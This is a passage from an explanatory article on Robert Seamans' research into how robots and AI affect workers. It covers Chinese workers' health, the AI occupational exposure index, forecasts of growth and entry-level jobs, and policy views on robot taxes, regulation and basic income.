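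Seamans told NYU Stern, "Our research does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful", and he recommended retraining, skill development and support for workers as firms modernise. The paper also suggests targeted help for small firms. These are reasonable precautions if robots displace workers, but the study does not estimate how many workers would need retraining or test whether it would help them.

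### Workers' health in China

Robots can affect people who keep their jobs as well as those who lose them. They take over heavy or dangerous tasks, which should prevent injuries, but they may also make workers fear for their jobs. In *Pain or Anxiety?*, a 2023 working paper published in final form in 2024, Liu, Luo and Seamans looked for both effects among Chinese manufacturing workers.

Liu and colleagues used two household surveys. In the first, which covered six years between 2000 and 2015, people reported whether they had been ill or injured in the previous four weeks. In the second, which ran every two years from 2010 to 2016, people reported how often they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. Liu and colleagues averaged those answers into a stress score from 1 to 5. Because the two surveys covered different people, they could not tell whether the workers whose physical health improved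 were the ones who became more stressed.

The researchers estimated robot exposure in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually includes a city and its surroundings, from national robot counts and the local mix of industries in 2000. They then examined how workers' health changed as exposure rose, controlling for factors such as age, education, household income and local air quality.

#### Less illness

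A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a drop of about 0.75 percentage points in the share of workers reporting illness or injury. That is a reduction of roughly 8 percent, since 9.6 percent of workers in the sample had reported an illness or injury. Muscle pain, rashes and coughs also became less common.

The fall in illness was statistically significant among workers under 42 and among those with no more than 12 years of education, but not among older or more educated workers. Liu and colleagues suggest that younger workers do more of the physically demanding jobs. But a rough calculation from the published standard errors shows that the difference between the estimates for younger and older workers could be due to chance.

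Local conditions might also affect both health and robot use. A prefecture whose factories are prospering may both buy robots and improve its clinics. To account for this, the researchers chose Japanese robot use as an instrument, a variable that helps predict robot use in China but should have no other connection to Chinese workers' health. If Japanese carmakers install more robots because the technology has improved, Chinese carmakers are likely to do so too, regardless of local conditions. Acemoglu and Restrepo had used European robot data in the same way in their study of the United States.

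With the instrument, the estimated fall in illness or injury was more than twice as large, at about 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation. Liu and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their main findings, but the estimate for muscle pain changed from a significant fall to a small, non-significant rise. This weakens the explanation that robots helped by taking over heavy lifting, since muscle pain is the complaint that less lifting should reduce most directly.

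The instrument also does not rule out the possibility that industries with many robots changed in other ways. For example, if vehicle factories in both countries adopted cleaner paint systems as well as robots, workers might cough less because of the paint systems.

#### More stress

The evidence on stress is weaker. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a rise in stress of about 0.045 points on the five-point scale, less than a tenth of the usual variation between workers. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the 5 percent that economists usually apply. Using the Japanese instrument gave almost the same estimate.

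Among workers aged 42 and over, the increase was about 0.08 points and clearly significant. The researchers suggest that older workers have less time to learn a new occupation if a robot takes over their current one. The estimate for younger workers was less than half as large and not significant, though again the difference between the age groups could be due to chance. The increase was significant at the 5 percent level for men. The estimate for women was larger but much less precise, and was not significant at that level. Among less educated workers, the increase was significant only at the 10 percent level, and there were too few highly educated workers for a useful comparison.

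Other research makes the fear of job loss plausible. Fortune (2022) reports that, in a study of more than 15,000 Chinese families, robot exposure reduced employment by 7.5 percent and hourly wages by 9 percent. People who kept working worked 14 percent more hours. Liu and colleagues controlled for working hours in their stress analysis, so if robots cause stress partly through longer days, their estimate would omit some of that stress.

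Job losses could also distort the results on physical health. The researchers studied people in manufacturing occupations, so anyone who left factory work dropped out of the sample. If robots replaced the workers with the most dangerous jobs, the average health of those who remained would improve even if no one became healthier. Earlier studies of American and German workers, which Liu and colleagues cite, also found fewer injuries and worse mental health. This makes the pattern more credible, but studies of people still at work can have the same bias.

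The study also relies on imputed exposure, the method that Seamans's American survey work later challenged. If China has robot hubs too, the exposure figures will be wrong for some prefectures. The Japanese instrument does not solve this problem, because it uses the same local mix of industries. Seamans has another paper on the subject, *Robots at Work in China*, with Liu and Jia, but it does not appear to be public yet.

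## What he expects AI to do to work

Seamans expects AI to change work much as electricity and computers did, gradually and with more jobs created than lost. In the November 2025 interview with Singh, he said AI will eliminate some jobs, create others that do not exist yet, and significantly change a third group, which is the largest. He thinks people focus too much on the jobs that may disappear. New jobs are hard to study in advance, but in CBS News' *Want to work in AI* he said he expects companies to hire people who can explain AI tools to managers in plain language, auditors who test the tools for bias and factual errors, and instructors who train staff to use them.

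### The occupational exposure index

To find out which jobs AI is most likely to change, Seamans built the AI Occupational Exposure Index with Raj and the computer scientist Edward Felten. They began in 2018 by choosing ten areas where AI was making progress, including language modelling and image generation. They linked each area to human abilities, partly through crowdsourced judgements, and then used O*NET, the US government's database of what jobs involve, to link those abilities to occupations.

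An occupation's score is essentially a weighted average of the scores of the abilities it requires. Suppose written comprehension scores 0.8 and physical strength 0.2. A job that depends three-quarters on comprehension and one-quarter on strength scores 0.65, while a job with the opposite mix scores 0.35.

After language models and image generators improved sharply in late 2022 and early 2023, the team produced a separate index for each. University teachers were among the twenty occupations most exposed to language models. The twenty most exposed to image generators included graphic designers, but also chemical engineers, air traffic controllers and mathematicians, who often visualise things in three dimensions.

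Seamans told Singh that a high score means a job is likely to change, not that it will disappear. But the index does not distinguish between AI that does a job and AI that helps the person doing it, so it cannot show that changed jobs will outnumber lost ones. He bases that claim on the history of earlier technologies.

### How much growth, and how soon

Seamans suggested to Singh that AI might raise economic growth by around 10 percent, and called that figure the floor. He meant a relative increase, since he described a doubling of growth as a 100 percent increase. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would therefore grow at 2.2 percent, and after ten years it would be 24.3 percent larger instead of 21.9 percent. He considers forecasts that growth will double "wildly optimistic". At 4 percent a year, the economy would be 48 percent larger after ten years.

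The 10 percent figure is a rough benchmark from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. Seamans said he was not enough of a macroeconomist to have figures of his own. His lower bound would be hard to detect, because annual growth often varies by much more than 0.2 percentage points.

He expects firms to need three to five years to adjust to AI, and thinks the wider economy could take five to ten years to show the benefit, which would be between 2030 and 2035, counting from the interview. Computers followed a similar path. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs* notes that American firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s. Firms first had to buy business software, retrain workers and reorganise. Factories also took time to benefit from electricity.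 Many gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more from later giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the floor.

His robot research helps explain such delays. Firms benefit from robots only after making complementary investments, and Seamans told Singh that they find the right ones through experiments and many failed attempts, though integrators can help. This supports his view that AI's benefits will arrive slowly and unevenly, but he cannot infer from it how much growth to expect.

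Seamans was cautious about the timing of AI's economic effects well before ChatGPT. In *AI and the Economy* (2019), he and Jason Furman, who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers while Seamans worked there, argued that AI could raise productivity growth but might have mixed effects on workers, particularly in the short run. In the title of a Forbes article that October, Seamans asked whether AI would stimulate the cooling economy and answered "Not Any Time Soon".

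That forecast has held up so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, is still growing at about its recent rate. However, the same would be true if AI never added much. An increase as small as the minimum he forecasts might even have begun without showing up in the figures.

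### Finance and entry-level jobs

Seamans hopes that AI will make education and healthcare more personal, but he expects "quite a bit of substitution" in finance, insurance and real estate. He told Singh that firms may rely on fewer entry-level analysts and that there was some early evidence of this.

A month later, in Burleigh's *Is AI really killing finance and banking jobs* (2025), Seamans said AI is "often a scapegoat" for layoffs caused by weak demand, uncertainty about tariffs or overhiring after the pandemic. Despite several rounds of layoffs, Goldman Sachs had about 1,800 more employees in September 2025 than a year earlier. Bank of America had four fewer. Seamans may be right on both points if banks hire fewer juniors without dismissing many people. An Accenture banking specialist told Burleigh that many banks hope to use productivity gains to put off hiring for 24 months.

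The Columbia business professor Daniel Keum was less worried about junior bankers. He told Burleigh that banking and consulting are hard to automate because clients do not tolerate mistakes and no two deals are alike. He considered accountants more vulnerable. Seamans's research offers little evidence on this question, because robots do not do analysts' work and the exposure index does not predict whether AI will replace workers.

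Brynjolfsson, Seamans's co-author on the robot studies, has stronger evidence about young workers in general. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The latest version reports a 19 percent gap, but uses a simpler measure that does not adjust for changes affecting whole firms. By that measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

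The 19 percent comes from comparing two groups of occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the first now has 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the second group's 110. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment was flat or rising, which fits Seamans's distinction between substitution and augmentation.

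It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused:

- **Education:** In the main regression, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9 points after the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation.
- **Other data:** A Census Bureau household survey showed a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to rule out chance. The payroll records showed 13.2 points over a comparable period.
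- **Timing:** Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites a study in which job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.
- **Method:** In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

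*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) points out that the payroll study also does not look at finance separately, and adds that firms could use AI to get more work from junior teams of the same size.

Studies using Seamans's exposure index have found different results for young workers and for the workforce as a whole. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure, including versions of the index. In each case, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR used the index to compare workers of all ages and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points among the least exposed. Both can be true because the youngest workers are a small part of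 the workforce.

OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms, which found that entry-level employment grew by 12 percent at the firms investing most in AI. As with robots, though, a firm that is already growing may both buy more technology and hire more people.

### How far AI resembles robots

AI has spread much faster than robots. Seamans told Singh that about one to two percent of American firms had adopted robots, which have been in factories since the 1960s. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau estimate that about 20 percent of firms use AI, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. An office can start using a chatbot without safety cages, fixtures or a new production line, so the history of robots is a poor guide to how quickly firms will try AI.

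It may be a better guide to how long they take to benefit. SIEPR reports that even firms with AI often use it in only one or two business functions, and that 80 percent of executives in an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey had not yet seen it change headcount or improve productivity.

Software development offers a more detailed example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and software releases by 30 percent. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's MIT Sloan article on the study, attributes the difference to people still doing many of the tasks between writing code and releasing it.

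These bottlenecks fit Seamans's emphasis on complementary investments, but the researchers told Eastwood that AI should be able to address them as it improves. Unlike a robot arm, which cannot redesign the production line around it, AI can test and review code as well as write it.

His forecast for jobs also depends on whether workers can move to different work. Seamans (2026), in *AI and Shocks to Labor Demand, Labor Supply and Labor Mobility*, argued that new technology should increase employment, but that people need to move from work where demand is falling to work where it is rising. As early evidence that they do, he cited his research on freelancers who changed what they offered on the job platform Upwork after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers may find this easier than employees, who usually have to persuade a new employer to hire them.

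Even freelancers may struggle to move into the kinds of work that are growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. In another study, demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent, but few writers could quickly switch to that work.

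Seamans suggested that AI might make such moves easier by helping people learn. He pointed to a study of customer-service staff in which the least experienced gained the most from an AI assistant. SIEPR puts the gain at 15 percent overall and 30 percent for novices and less-skilled workers. Beginners benefit only if companies hire them, and the payroll study suggests that companies are doing so less often in occupations exposed to AI. Seamans ended his presentation by calling for more research.

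People who reject the comparison with earlier technologies think AI may leave workers with too few other jobs. According to SIEPR, they point to its rapid spread and its effect on many kinds of white-collar work at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that it could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent. If AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into, the past is much less reassuring.

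The Stanford lab tracks twelve signs of an economy in which machines replace labour so well that capital alone can drive growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two was capital's share of income, which was rising long before generative AI. The indicators give little reason to abandon Seamans's analogy now, but they do not show what more capable systems will do.

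### Policy

Seamans has opposed a robot tax since at least 2017, when he wrote *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed* for Forbes. He returned to the subject in 2021 with *Tax not the robots*, for Brookings. One practical difficulty is that manufacturers interviewed for the census questions disagreed about what counted as a robot. A tax would also fall on adopters, which tend to be growing.

The best argument for a robot tax is that the tax system may already favour machines. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and a robot could do the same work for $52,000 a year. Payroll tax raises the cost of employing the worker to $53,825, so the employer saves money by choosing the robot. A robot tax could remove that incentive. A payroll tax cut could too, without requiring officials to define a robot, but the government would have to replace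 the revenue.

Seamans told Singh that if he had to choose, he would rather not regulate AI, because he worries about slowing innovation. But he accepts that many healthcare regulations exist for good reason, and in 2023 he argued in Forbes that political advertisements should disclose their use of AI. Supporters of regulation can reply that accidents and misuse harm people who never chose to use AI, and that companies have little incentive to take that harm into account. Seamans himself noted that American companies that sell in Europe must think about European rules anyway, so the United States might sometimes do better to regulate first and set standards that suit its own companies.

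He is more enthusiastic about collecting data. The Census Bureau already asks firms about AI, and he would like it to ask individual workplaces whether and how they use it. Payroll records are quicker and already show monthly changes by age and occupation, but they over-represent large firms, and the payroll study infers AI's role from people's occupations, not from what their employers use. A workplace survey could fill that gap, especially if the Bureau linked it to employment records.

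Seamans also supports helping workers adapt. He recommended retraining after the minimum-wage study, and he contributed to Lee, Soroushian and colleagues' *Proactively Developing and Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (2025), a workforce policy report with sixteen authors. He opposes a universal basic income, partly because paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year. He told Singh that he would rather improve existing programmes, such as healthcare for people who lose their jobs and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the incomes of low-paid workers.

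However, retraining and help after a layoff may not reach the young people in the payroll study. Employers are hiring fewer beginners, and the tax credit does not help someone who has not found work. Apprenticeships or subsidies for entry-level hiring would help these young people more directly.
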